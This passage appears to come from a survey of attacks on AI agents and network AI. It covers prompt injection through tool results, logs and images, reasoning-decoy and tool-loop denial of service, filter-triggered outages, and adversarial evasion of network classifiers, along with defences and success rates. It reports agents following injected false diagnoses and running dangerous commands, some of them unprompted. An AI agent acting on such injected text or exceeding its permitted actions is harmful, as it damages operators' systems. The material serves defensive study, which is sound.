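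Style is one of several unreliable cues to a text's role. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) found that fine-tuned models told roles apart by the type of task and by closeness to the start of the text. Edelman and colleagues tested six commercial models in a simulated workplace, using forged user messages inside tool results that imitated both a user's style and the markers of a user message. GPT-5.4 carried out harmful requests 49.8% of the time when they came from the real user and 47.8% of the time when they came from a forged message. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rates were 34.8% and 22.0%. For four of the six models, the forged message was more than 90% as effective as the real one. The test let the attacker place any characters in the tool result, which some real tools would prevent.

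The same researchers trained an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, to resist messages that imitated only a user's style, but it remained vulnerable to imitated markers. Training a model against known attacks may therefore shift it from relying on one bad cue to relying on another.

Other experiments suggest that models hold information about what a command is for, but don't always use it. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave two small models commands that they should either carry out or summarise. Probes distinguished the two cases with a score of about 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even after the researchers reversed the usual link with quotation marks. The researchers then replaced the part of one model's internal state that the probes had read with the corresponding part from a run that called for a different tool. The replacement never changed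 the choice of tool in layers 8 to 16, but changed it in 82% to 98% of cases in layers 18 to 22. A signal that a probe can read in early layers may therefore have little effect on the model's action until later layers.

This doesn't contradict the findings on role confusion, because the prompts in these probe tests accurately stated what the model should do with the command. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) used probes to identify source labels in four open-weight models with 97.5% to 100% accuracy, but its control tests ruled out that the probes had found an abstract representation of the source. One of these tests reworded the attribution while keeping the source the same.

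### What the impossibility proofs assume

Several researchers have tried to prove that no complete fix exists. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider models in which trusted and untrusted text pass through the same layers, no tamper-proof label keeps them apart, and those layers produce the decision to call a tool. They require that such decisions depend only on what untrusted text means, not on its spelling or encoding.

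One part of the proof concerns telling the two kinds of text apart. If both are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if the model's internal states for trusted and untrusted text never overlap and 0 if they are distributed identically. With a TV of 0.9, even the best classifier would be wrong 5% of the time. The other part is about training. There are endless ways to write the same request, and training covers finitely many, so good behaviour on the training examples cannot guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

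This shows that training gives no guarantee, but not that every such model can be successfully attacked. The proof also assumes that the internal states overlap. Pant and colleagues measured considerable overlap in one model, but the design does not require it, since the two-layer rule that Edelman and colleagues describe would keep the states apart.

The theorem doesn't apply to systems in which separate software authorises tool calls, or to designs that label tokens in a way an attacker can't alter. ASIDE, for example, labels data tokens by applying a fixed rotation to the numbers that represent them. This improved separation scores by 12 to 44 percentage points, but a reliable label evidently isn't enough if the model still has to learn what to do about it. On one set of injections, the average attack success rate only fell from 45.6% to 28.1%.

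In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove that a defence that rewrites prompts before the model reads them can't leave safe prompts unchanged, give similar prompts similar rewrites, and make every prompt safe all at once. Each prompt has a danger score and counts as safe if its score is below a threshold. On a gradual path from a safe prompt to an unsafe one, the defence leaves every prompt before the threshold unchanged. It must then also leave the prompt exactly at the threshold unchanged, because similar prompts get similar rewrites. But that prompt's score isn't below the threshold, so the defence has failed to make every prompt safe.

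The proof is correct, and the proof checker Lean has verified it, but it applies to few real defences. Text changes one token at a time, so there is no gradual path between prompts. A separate theorem for finite sets of prompts shows only that a defence that makes every prompt safe must turn some different prompts into the same text. A filter that replaces every attack with a standard refusal is designed to do that. Bhatt and colleagues exclude better training, changes to the model's architecture, checks on its output and filters that reject inputs.

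### When a document should change what an agent does

A more serious difficulty remains even if a model separates instructions from data perfectly. Suppose the ticket contains no request and only reports that the billing server has hung and that the duty engineer has approved a restart. A useful agent should restart the server if the report is true, but leave it alone if a stranger made the report up. The ticket has the same words in both cases, and all of them are data, so separating instructions from data doesn't help the agent decide.

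*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) analyses such cases using contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and the conditions under which it may be shared. The paper applies the same questions to an agent's actions. An attacker succeeds by supplying a false answer to one of them, such as an invented approval.

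In their proof, p is the probability that the agent acts, given everything it can observe. If a genuine case and an attack look identical to the agent, p must be the same in both. The agent wrongly acts in the attack with probability p and wrongly refuses in the genuine case with probability 1 − p. These add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. An agent that acts on only 5% of such attacks would refuse 95% of the genuine requests that look the same.

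This is the most convincing of the three arguments, because it doesn't depend on how the model works and would apply equally to a person at a help desk. But it requires a pair of cases that the agent can't tell apart, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian don't claim that every system has one. If the operations agent can look up approvals in the operator's own records, it can tell real approvals from invented ones, and the theorem doesn't apply. Each such check covers only some of the claims a stranger might make, so the problem gets harder as the agent is allowed to do more kinds of things based on a document.

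Clearer instructions can also remove some of the ambiguity. In another of their experiments, colleagues' emails asked the agent to do a permitted task and also to send an outsider a message that nobody had approved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the message 6% of the time, GPT-5.4 34% and GPT-5.2 65%. After the user stated that external messages needed their approval, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 never sent it, and the rate for GPT-5.2 fell to 12%.

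### Whether rare failures are good enough

One reply to all three arguments is that an imperfect boundary can still be useful. None of the proofs establishes how often attacks succeed, and training clearly makes models ignore many injected instructions. Pant and colleagues tried five well-known kinds of injection on two small open-weight models, and both models refused every time.

The reply holds for careless attackers and accidental instructions, like the email that asked for a confirmation, but it is weaker against someone who can choose and revise the text. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's fixed emails got an assistant to send an unauthorised message in 0.67% of scenarios, but the figure rose to 96.7% when an attacking model could rewrite the emails after each failure.

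Repetition helps even an attacker who learns nothing from failed attempts. If each ticket has an independent 1% chance of triggering a restart, 100 tickets have a 63% chance of triggering at least one. If the chance per ticket is 1 in 10,000, 100 tickets have only a 1% chance. A low failure rate therefore protects the operator best when attempts take a lot of money or effort, or when someone is likely to notice the early ones. The acceptable rate also depends on what a single success can do. A 1% failure rate may be acceptable for an agent that drafts replies for staff to check, but hardly for one that can restart the billing server with nothing outside the model to stop it.

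## How an input can exhaust an AI service

An attacker who can't get the telecom operator's agent to restart the billing server may still be able to keep the agent too busy to be useful. The attacker only needs inputs that take far more computing resources to process than to send, so denial of service can work even when the model answers correctly and breaks no rules.

### Where the cost of a request comes from

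Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, approximate the cost of a request as

cost ≈ κ × (input tokens + reasoning tokens + answer tokens)

Here κ is the average cost of processing one token. A model can read input tokens in parallel but must write output tokens one at a time, so providers usually charge more for output. Reasoning tokens are the intermediate steps that many recent models write before answering, often hidden from the user. Their number depends on how much work the input seems to need, and a question of a few dozen words can produce many thousands.

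The formula understates the computing resources that very long requests use. The model relates each new token to all the earlier ones, so part of the computation grows with the square of the length. The server also stores intermediate results for every token of every active request in a key-value cache. Each request's results occupy the graphics processor's memory until the request ends, which leaves less room for other users.

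An agent costs more again, because the model usually rereads all the earlier results after every tool call. If the first prompt has P tokens and each tool result adds T, then N runs of the model read a total of

N × P + T × N(N − 1)/2

input tokens. With P = 2,000 and T = 1,000, ten runs read 65,000 tokens and twenty runs read 230,000. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, checked the mechanism by adding 400 tokens of padding to the first result of a document search. Each of the next three model calls read about 400 tokens more than normal, although the later results contained no padding.

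### Why counting requests is not enough

Suppose the telecom operator's public chat runs on a server that processes one request at a time. It can handle 10 ordinary requests a second and receives 8. Now suppose that 5% of the requests cost 20 times as much as the others. An ordinary request takes 0.1 seconds and an expensive one takes 2 seconds, so the average is

0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.195 seconds

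Capacity falls to 1/0.195, or about 5.1 requests a second. Since 8 still arrive each second, the queue grows by almost 3 requests a second. After a minute, about 170 requests are waiting and a new customer waits more than half a minute. After ten minutes the wait is over five minutes, and it keeps growing for as long as the attack lasts.

A monitor that counts requests shows nothing unusual, because the total is still 8 a second. The attacker sends only 24 requests a minute, which three accounts could send even if each were limited to ten a minute. An attacker using ordinary requests would have to send 480 a minute to add the same amount of work.

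The queue grows without limit once expensive requests make up more than about 1.3% of the traffic, but customers suffer before that. If requests arrive at random and the server takes them in order, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives the average wait:

wait = (arrival rate × average squared processing time) / (2 × share of time the server is idle)

Because the formula squares the processing time, a few long requests can greatly increase the average wait. Without any long requests, the average wait is 0.2 seconds. If 1% of requests are long, it is about 4.2 seconds, even though the server can still keep up. *A Queueing Theoretic Perspective on Low-Latency LLM Inference with Variable Token Length* (Yang, Jiao and Xu, 2024) applied this kind of model to language models and found that limiting the output of a very small fraction of requests can greatly reduce delays. In the telecom example,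 capping requests at five times the ordinary processing time would cut the average wait from 4.2 seconds to 0.3.

Liu and colleagues simulated a server of this kind, in which eight graphics processors worked on one request at a time. They replaced some simple factual questions with hostile prompts that lead to long reasoning. When 5% of the requests were hostile and responses could run to about 32,000 tokens, the hostile requests took up 48.3% of the computing time. Each therefore used about 18 times as much computing time as an ordinary request, close to the figure in the example. The table shows the results when 10% were hostile.

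| Longest response allowed | Computing time taken by hostile requests | Fall in legitimate requests served per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 4K tokens | 27.4% | 28.5% |
| 8K tokens | 43.0% | 34.1% |
| 16K tokens | 57.2% | 44.7% |
| 32K tokens | 64.3% | 49.8% |

Modern servers usually handle this better because they use continuous batching, which means they process many requests together and admit a new one whenever any of them finishes. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested continuous batching against attacks that produce very long outputs. When 50% to 75% of the requests were hostile, other users waited only about 3% to 6% longer for the first token of their answer.

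Batching stops a long request from blocking the short ones behind it, but the queue still grows if the total work exceeds what the server can do. Batching also depends on free memory. When the key-value cache is full, new requests have to wait for space, and the server may interrupt running requests and redo part of their work later. An attack that Wang and colleagues designed to fill this cache made the wait for the first token up to 742 times as long. Operators who rely on batching therefore need to monitor memory use as well as the number and length of requests.

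### Inputs that make a model work longer

These attacks predate reasoning models. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) searched for inputs of a fixed size that would take the most time or energy to process. They argued that engineers optimise systems for the average input, and that an attacker can exploit the gap between the average and the worst case.

In text, part of this gap comes from spelling. A rare 16-letter word took 4 tokens, the same word with a typo took 7, and 16 characters of alternating letters and slashes took 16. Another part comes from hardware that saves energy by skipping multiplications by zero, since some inputs leave fewer zeros to skip. The researchers used gradients to find such inputs when they had the model's parameters. Otherwise they used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the inputs that performed best so far.

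Language models often needed about 30 times as much time and energy for these inputs, while the effect on image models was smaller. One 50-character input raised the response time of Microsoft's Azure translator from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. This increase is 6,000-fold largely because the baseline was so fast, but six seconds is still a long time to translate 50 characters. According to *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), later researchers produced similar effects by tampering with a model's training data or parameters.

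Reasoning models made it possible to exhaust an AI service with ordinary language. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) used indirect injection, placing a decoy problem in a document that a model would read to answer someone else's question. The model worked through the decoy in its reasoning and then answered the question as usual.

The decoys that used the most reasoning tokens were long rather than difficult. Three models used an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens on a Sudoku, compared with 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suggest that many small, checkable steps lead a model to find errors and backtrack more often.

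The tests covered nine models and three sets of questions. The largest increase was 46-fold, when OpenAI's o1 went from about 160 reasoning tokens to 7,440 on questions about short passages. On questions that came with long web articles, o1 went from 570 to 7,150, a 13-fold increase. The number of extra tokens was almost the same in both cases, so the multiple depends mostly on how little reasoning the original question needed. On both sets, o1's answers were no less accurate than before, so a user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

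Newer models have not become more resistant. Under attack, GPT-5 wrote about 3,600 reasoning tokens, compared with 2,200 for the older o3-mini, although both wrote about 560 without the attack. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, wrote 3,900 under attack, compared with 1,700 for Claude 3.7.

The effect varied more among coding agents. With the decoy in a skill file, which holds reusable instructions for an agent, reasoning tokens rose 2.8-fold in Claude Code, 4.3-fold in Codex and 12.7-fold in OpenCode. The code all three wrote still passed every test.

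Attackers can also type such problems directly into a chat. For their ReasoningBomb method, Liu and colleagues trained a model to write short puzzles in natural language. Ten target models responded to these puzzles with an average of 18,759 tokens, six to seven times as many as they wrote for ordinary questions. In a test on one model, a pair of detectors, one for inputs and one for outputs, flagged only 1.6% of the puzzles. But a prompt that works in a chat may do little inside a document. When Kumar and colleagues tried ReasoningBomb in their own set-up, o1's reasoning grew by only about 12%.

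### Loops of tool calls

A limit on the length of each response doesn't limit an agent's total output, because an agent can produce many responses for one task. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) exploited this in *Beyond Max Tokens* with a tool server that the attacker controlled. When an agent called the tool, the server replied with progress messages that prompted further calls with long arguments. It returned the correct result only at the end.

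The researchers tested six models on 464 queries from two collections. On one collection, the attack made Mistral Large generate an average of 57,255 tokens per query, compared with 87 without the attack, a 658-fold increase. On the other, Llama 3.3 70B generated 81,830 tokens instead of 260, and completed 96.2% of the tasks, compared with 98.1% without the attack. No single response could exceed 16,384 tokens, but a chain of ten responses can use ten times that. With 25 queries running at once, the attack filled 35% to 74% of the key-value cache, so it could slow the service for other users as well as raise costs.

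To do this, the attacker has to control a tool the agent already uses. That is a much stronger position than being able to file a ticket, and these multiples don't show what a customer of the telecom operator could achieve.

### Attacks on the bill

Cloud software often responds to a growing queue by renting more machines. In the worked example, the expensive requests raise the workload from 0.8 servers to 8 × 0.195 = 1.56 servers. Automatic scaling would start a second server, so customers would notice little, but the operator would pay for twice as many machines. Security researchers call this denial of wallet. A company that buys access to a model by the token is exposed in the same way, because the provider supplies the capacity and charges for it. If users pay a fixed subscription, the company offering it bears the cost. An outsider who uses an open model server for their own work also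 runs up the operator's bill, without any special input.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much tool results can raise the cost of a session. Their attacks used oversized results, requests for further calls, or both. At list prices, 69 attacked sessions cost an average of $0.82 and at most $3.40, while nine ordinary sessions cost an average of $0.014. The comparison is rough because the ordinary sessions had a different task. In a separate test where every session had four turns, the simplest attack raised the cost by only 25% to 31%. Most of the danger therefore seems to come from prolonging a session, which also makes the total cost grow with the square of the number of calls.

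A spending cap limits the bill, but if all customers share the cap, an attacker can cause a denial of service by using up the day's budget, which stops the chat for everyone. Separate budgets for each session or account contain the damage better, although an attacker may be able to open many accounts.

### Filters that reject legitimate users

An attacker can also make a service unavailable without using much computing time, by getting its safety filter to reject harmless requests. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes attacks that exploit these false positives. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) explains a version in which the attacker adds text to a prompt template in the victim's software. The software sends this text with every request, and the filter rejects most of the requests. The attacker needs a way to change the template, and the victim can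 end the attack by inspecting the template and removing the added text.

Disrupting a live product required much less access. Anthropic's developer documentation page *handle streaming refusals* contained a fixed string that made Claude refuse, so that developers could test how their software handled refusals. Olejnik pointed out on a security blog that anyone could put such a string into a document, log or bug ticket. The model call might then end immediately, and an automated review would stop before doing its checks. At the telecom operator, a single ticket could have disabled the operations agent for as long as the software kept including that ticket in the context. According to Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, Anthropic has since patched the behaviour, and the string no longer worked as of May 2026.

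The patch removes one convenient trigger, but any text that a filter reliably rejects could have the same effect. If the operator dropped the offending ticket and continued with the rest, an attacker could exempt a document from review by adding forbidden text to it. Sending rejected tickets to a person avoids both problems but takes staff time, which an attacker can also waste.

Safety checks that use a reasoning model can themselves become slow. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a hard token limit on such a check either lets unchecked actions through or blocks legitimate users.

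### What limits cost honest users

A token quota tracks load better than a request count because requests that cause more work use more of the quota. In the worked example, each hostile request would use as much of the quota as 20 ordinary ones. But a quota must be tied to an identity, which is a weakness for a public chat without logins. It also affects honest customers with long documents or difficult questions.

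Capping response length reduces the harm, as it did in the simulation with 10% hostile traffic, but it also cuts off answers to legitimate users. Liu and colleagues therefore consider low caps often impractical for reasoning models. A chat about tariffs would probably lose little from a cap of 4K tokens, but the operations agent might be unable to finish diagnosing a complicated fault. Time limits have a similar drawback, and they also cut off ordinary requests when the server is slow for some other reason.

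Kumar and colleagues suggest setting the amount of reasoning according to the user's question alone, since an attacker may have written the documents. This would stop a decoy from increasing the amount of reasoning, but a short question about a long log can require a lot of it. In their tests, rewording the documents first removed most or all of the extra reasoning but reduced accuracy from 60% to between 40% and 50%. Using another model to keep only the relevant passages roughly halved accuracy against decoys tailored to the document, and did worse against generic ones. Three existing detectors of harmful prompts flagged none of the attacks.

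Admission control means deciding whether to accept work before starting it. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built a gateway that calculates the most tokens a model call could use, by adding the length of its input to the longest output allowed. The gateway reserves this amount from the task's budget, refuses the call if too little is left, and returns any unused tokens afterwards. Since no call can exceed its reservation, the whole task can't exceed its budget, however the model behaves. Retries draw on a separate reserve that never refills, so an attacker can't obtain more tokens by causing errors.

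The gateway worked best against oversized tool results. With the largest results, an unprotected agent used about 913,000 tokens per task, and the gateway reduced this by 76.9% while lowering the success rate by 3 percentage points. Against padding added to several results, it saved 22.5% of the tokens at the highest intensity, but the success rate fell from 57% to 43%. Against repeated false timeouts, it saved only 5.1% of the tokens.

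Honest users saw little difference overall. With no attack, success rates across five domains stayed at 76% with one model and rose from 83% to 86% with the other. In the telecom domain, token use rose by 9.1% and 4.6%, and success rates changed by only two or three points in either direction. The main burden is probably preparation, because the operator must specify each task's steps in advance and be able to check independently that each step is complete. This approach suits routine customer service better than investigating an unfamiliar fault.

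Loop limits can interrupt legitimate work. Zhang and colleagues tested a limit of five consecutive turns with tool calls on 60 legitimate workflows that needed 8 to 12 steps, and it interrupted all of them. A revised limit that accounted for how fast the context was growing interrupted none. Combined with limits on context size and spending, the revised limit still stopped all 41 recorded attacks in a replay. This was a static test, and an attacker who knew the thresholds could keep growth below them. The researchers also tested the full set of limits on seven sequences they had built, most of them designed to avoid the growth check. It stopped all seven at a cost of no more than $0.105.

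Spending caps also interrupted legitimate work in these experiments. With a fixed cap of $0.10 per session, an agent completed 13 of 24 long workflows. It completed 22 when the software could release up to $0.16 after verifying progress, though the larger budget alone might explain the improvement. The fixed cap interrupted nine workflows after the agent had reached nine of ten milestones in each, so the operator paid for most of the work but got no finished task.

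## Laboratory attacks on AI that runs networks

The telecom operator's traffic classifier reads a list of numbers that other software calculates from each connection's packets. An attacker can change the packets but can't edit the list directly. Many researchers do edit it directly in their experiments, so their results can make evasion look easier than it is.

### Altered traffic has to work

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish real objects, such as programs or packets, from the features a model reads. A gradient attack produces a list of features that would fool the model. The attacker then has to find a real object with those features, and there may not be one.

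Suppose the classifier uses a connection's number of packets, total bytes and mean packet size. A connection with 100 packets and 60,000 bytes has a mean packet size of 600 bytes. A gradient attack might require 10% fewer bytes and a 10% larger mean, with the same number of packets. No connection can have these values, because 54,000 bytes in 100 packets give a mean of 540, not 660. The attacker could reach 660 by padding every packet with 60 bytes, but the total would then rise to 66,000. If the larger mean lowers the hostile score by 0.3 and the extra bytes raise it by 0.4, the padding makes detection more likely. Pierazzi and colleagues call such unintended changes side-effect features.

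They also set out four constraints on a real attack. The attacker needs a way to make the change, and the altered object must still do its job, look plausible to a person who inspects it, and survive any processing that comes before the model. These constraints are hard to meet with network traffic. A sender can pad or delay packets but has no direct control over the replies, and slowing a flood enough to make it look harmless also weakens it.

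Studies vary in how far they account for these limits. Nassiri et al. (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, changed features without applying any protocol rules, and they treat the result as a weakness of the model, not as evidence that such traffic could exist. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) moved the features of attack connections towards the average of harmless ones and kept them within plausible ranges, but this doesn't guarantee that anyone could send the traffic. Studies that use real packets can also leave doubt about whether the traffic would work. *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (2025) criticises one that put altered packets back into a traffic flow without properly explaining how the traffic stayed functional. According to *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), a paper on intrusion detection in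 industrial networks, success rates measured on features systematically overestimate what attackers can achieve.

Other researchers build the attack from packets. *PLAA* (2026) did this for five types of attack and six intrusion detectors. It compared the altered traffic with the original in length, timing and rate to check that it was still realistic. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* describes DiffuPac, which uses a generative model to blend hostile packets into harmless ones. DiffuPac needs no access to the detector, but it needs samples of normal traffic like the victim's, which an outsider may struggle to get.

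The constraints make evasion harder but still possible. Pierazzi and colleagues applied all four to Android malware, using a collection of 170,000 apps, and evaded both a leading malware classifier and a version its designers had hardened against such attacks. Each altered app took minutes to produce. Malware authors probably have more freedom than someone altering traffic, because an app can carry extra code that never runs. But *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) cites work on intrusion detectors in which practical evasion significantly reduced the accuracy of every model tested.

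Checking features for contradictions would do little to protect the telecom operator's classifier. The operator's own software calculates the features from real packets, so they always agree with one another. Such checks are more useful where an attacker can alter the readings themselves.

### Power grids

A power company estimates the state of its grid from meter readings. In the standard linear model, the readings are

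z = Hx

where x is the state of the grid and H describes how the grid is connected. A conventional check raises an alarm if no state could produce the readings, allowing for small measurement errors. An attacker who controls enough meters can get past it by reporting readings that fit a false state. Machine-learning detectors are meant to catch these attacks.

To fool such a detector as well, the attacker must change the readings again. The fast gradient sign method would add or subtract the same amount at every meter, and the altered readings would rarely fit any possible state of the grid. The change that misleads the new detector would therefore tend to set off the old check. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) compares this attack on images and on grid detectors, and concludes that it can't be both highly effective and stealthy on the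 grid. The altered readings must also preserve the physical effect of the original attack.

The conventional check therefore does hinder attacks copied from image research. It is probably less effective against an attacker who knows H, because they could limit their search to changes that fit the model.

### Radio controllers

An open radio access network (O-RAN) lets a mobile operator combine base-station equipment and software from different suppliers. Its near-real-time controller runs small programs called xApps, often from third parties, which read signal data from a shared database and adjust the network within 10 milliseconds to 1 second. *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN* (2023) considered a malicious xApp that slightly alters this data so that a legitimate xApp makes the wrong decision.

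In *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024) used real radio transmissions to test an attack on an xApp that detects jamming. The base station uses its fastest encoding when the xApp finds no jamming, and adapts the encoding to the poor signal when it does. A malicious xApp with write access to the database and complete knowledge of the target's model altered the data to make jammed signals look clean.

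One version of the target used spectrograms, which are pictures of signal strength by frequency and time, and the other used four performance measures, such as throughput and error rate. At the largest perturbation tested, accuracy fell from 98% to 0% for spectrograms and from 97.9% to 3.7% for performance measures. The researchers then sent data for three minutes and switched on a jammer halfway through. Under attack, throughput fell and transmission errors rose. The one-step attack reduced throughput slightly more than a five-step one, apparently because the five-step attack took longer to alter the newest data.

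Chiejina and colleagues tried two defences. Adversarial training helped little with spectrograms and somewhat more with performance measures. Distillation restored accuracy to 96% and 98.3%. In this method, a first network, the teacher, learns with its output probabilities softened by a temperature T:

P(i, T) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the network's raw score for label i. If the two raw scores are 4 and 0, the first label has a probability of 98% at T = 1 but only 60% at T = 10. A second network of the same design then learns to match both the teacher's softened probabilities and the correct labels, and the operator deploys this second network.

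The comparison put adversarial training at a disadvantage, because the training examples used perturbations of 0.02 while the tests went up to 0.1. It also favored distillation, which can make gradients too small to guide an attack without removing the perturbations that cause damage. Carlini and Wagner broke distillation on image classifiers in 2016 with a stronger attack, which Chiejina and colleagues list among those still to be tried.

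An xApp that can write to the database could replace a jammed spectrogram with an old clean one, so a more robust model would not solve the underlying problem. *Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC* (2024) considers a malicious xApp plausible because it costs little compared with setting up fake base-station equipment, and because the O-RAN Alliance's security group noted that the databases lacked authentication or authorisation. Restricting who can write to the databases would stop this attack however accurate the model is on perturbed inputs.

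### Operations agents that read logs

Agents that run networks also read text, which outsiders can use to attack them without access to any database. *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* (2026) argues for such agents in future mobile networks but warns that system logs and device metadata could carry injected prompts.

*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) tested prompt injection through logs on agents that diagnose faults in online services. The attacker could use only the service's public interface and knew nothing about the agent. An automated tool listed the pages and forms that accepted input, then sent faulty requests with the attacker's text in every field it could change. Servers often record the input that caused an error, so some of the text ended up in the logs. The errors also set off an alert, which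 started the agent.

The text contained a false but plausible explanation for the errors and a harmful fix, such as going back to a software version with known security holes, but it gave the agent no orders. The tests covered three applications, two agent designs, two models and three harmful fixes, with five trials of each combination. The agent proposed or carried out the attacker's fix in 90% of the 180 trials, including 96% of those with GPT-4o and 84% of those with the newer GPT-4.1.

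Ten conventional injections, such as telling the agent to ignore its instructions, never worked, even in the set-up easiest to attack. The agents identified about half of them as malicious. The false diagnosis worked more often because it resembled what the agent was looking for. Agents often added true details to it, such as the exact version of the server software, which would make the harmful fix more convincing to an engineer approving it.

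*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) used a stricter measure, which was whether the first dangerous command an agent tried to run matched the injected one word for word. The test used 32 attacks in cloud logs and similar records, with five trials each. Shah also gave the agents ten harmless records and counted how often they tried to run any dangerous command.

| Model | Ran injected command, allowed to fix faults | Ran injected command, told only to report | Ran a dangerous command with no attack, allowed to fix faults |
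|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last column suggests that Llama's result is partly due to a general tendency to act on any recommendation in a log. Telling agents only to report worked well for most models, but it also rules out automatic repair. Agents that recognised an attack did not always act safely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the injection in 72% of trials and never ran the injected command, but it tried other dangerous commands of its own in 19%.

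An agent without tools can still do harm by hiding an intrusion from the people who rely on it. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) inserted four kinds of injection into logs of attacks, then had GPT-4o-mini classify the logs, summarise them or recommend responses. False claims of authority made the model label 68% of malicious entries harmless. Text that imitated the end of the log and a final verdict corrupted 96% of summaries, mostly by making the model omit or downplay the attack.

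### Filters and sanitised logs

Detectors missed most of these injections. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed all of Pasquini and colleagues' attacks, and a third detector, DataSentinel, missed 85%. In Shah's test, Microsoft's filter caught one of the 32 attacks and Google's caught none, although both caught the same text when it was not inside a log entry. An operator who tests a filter on isolated attack phrases would therefore greatly overestimate how well it works.

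Pandey and Bhujang tried simpler measures. Marking each log field as untrusted data reduced the average attack success rate across all tasks and injections from 26.6% to 17.3%. Combining the markings with a keyword filter reduced it to 13.2%, and combining them with a fixed set of permitted outputs reduced it to 11.8%. These averages include injections that hardly ever worked, so they make the defences look more effective than they are. With the permitted outputs in place, an attacker who chose the best injection still succeeded in 33% of classifications and 38% of summaries.

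The most effective defence removed text written by outsiders from the logs before the agent read them. Pasquini and colleagues first ran their own attack tool with a harmless marker and noted every field where the marker appeared. During operation, their software replaced the contents of those fields with neutral labels, such as a numbered user name. Identical content got the same label, so the agent could still see that several errors involved one user. When they repeated the experiment with this defence, no attack succeeded. In a separate test without attacks, the agent solved 17 of 36 fault-handling tasks with the defence and 18 without it.

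The test favoured the defence because the defenders found the vulnerable fields with the same tool that carried out the attack. An attacker who discovered a field the tool had missed could still get text through. The method also works only if the agent doesn't need the removed text. An agent can usually do without the user name from a failed login, but the telecom operator's agent can't diagnose a fault if the customer's description has been removed from the trouble ticket.

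### Images that take over an agent

Some agents operate a computer by reading screenshots, so a picture on the screen is part of their input. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) used perturbed pictures to make such agents run an attacker's program. The attack achieves the result of a prompt injection by perturbing the input. Because the picture contains no readable instruction, a filter that looks for suspicious text will not detect it.

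The agents used Llama 3.2, an open-weight model, to control a Windows computer. The attacker knew the model's parameters but controlled only a patch covering about a seventh of the screen, such as a desktop background or a picture in a social media post. The attacker used projected gradient descent to adjust the patch until the model gave every token of the chosen program a probability above 99%. One of the two programs tested filled the computer's memory, and the other opened a website.

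A patch made for one request and one screen always worked for that pair but never on a different screen layout. Patches made from 12 requests and 12 screens worked on new requests and screens every time when the model always chose its most likely token, and in 75% to 90% of cases when it sampled more randomly. With different software for locating buttons and text on the screen, they worked in 40% to 98% of cases when the model always chose its most likely token. In another test, where the agent first had to open a browser and find the page, the two programs ran in 67% and 42% of cases on new screens.

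The attacker still has to know which model the agent uses. One patch worked on three versions of Llama 3.2 but failed on a fourth that the researchers had not optimised it for. Perturbations that only make a commercial model misdescribe a picture transfer between models much more easily, probably because many wrong descriptions count as success, whereas this attack requires the model to output an exact program of 33 or 52 tokens.

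Aichberger and colleagues call defence an open challenge. Among other defences, they suggest a separate checker that receives only the user's request and the agent's next action. The picture could not influence this checker directly, but the checker would have to recognise harmful actions without access to what was on the screen.

### From the testbed to a live network

A successful laboratory attack shows that a route exists, for example from a web form through a log to an agent's command. The success rate carries over less well to real networks, because laboratory conditions can favour either the attacker or the defender.

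Several of these experiments favoured the attacker. Chiejina and colleagues gave the malicious xApp full knowledge of the model. Shah's agents had tools that accepted any command, and Shah describes the results as an upper bound for agents with more limited tools. Pasquini and colleagues attacked applications that had no real faults, so agents had no true explanation to find instead of the false one. They also limited agents to 35 steps. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier tests of operations agents for using unrealistic environments. Their own tasks use real open-source software, and agents took an average of 68 steps on them. A longer investigation gives an agent more chances to read the injected text, but also more chances to find evidence against it.

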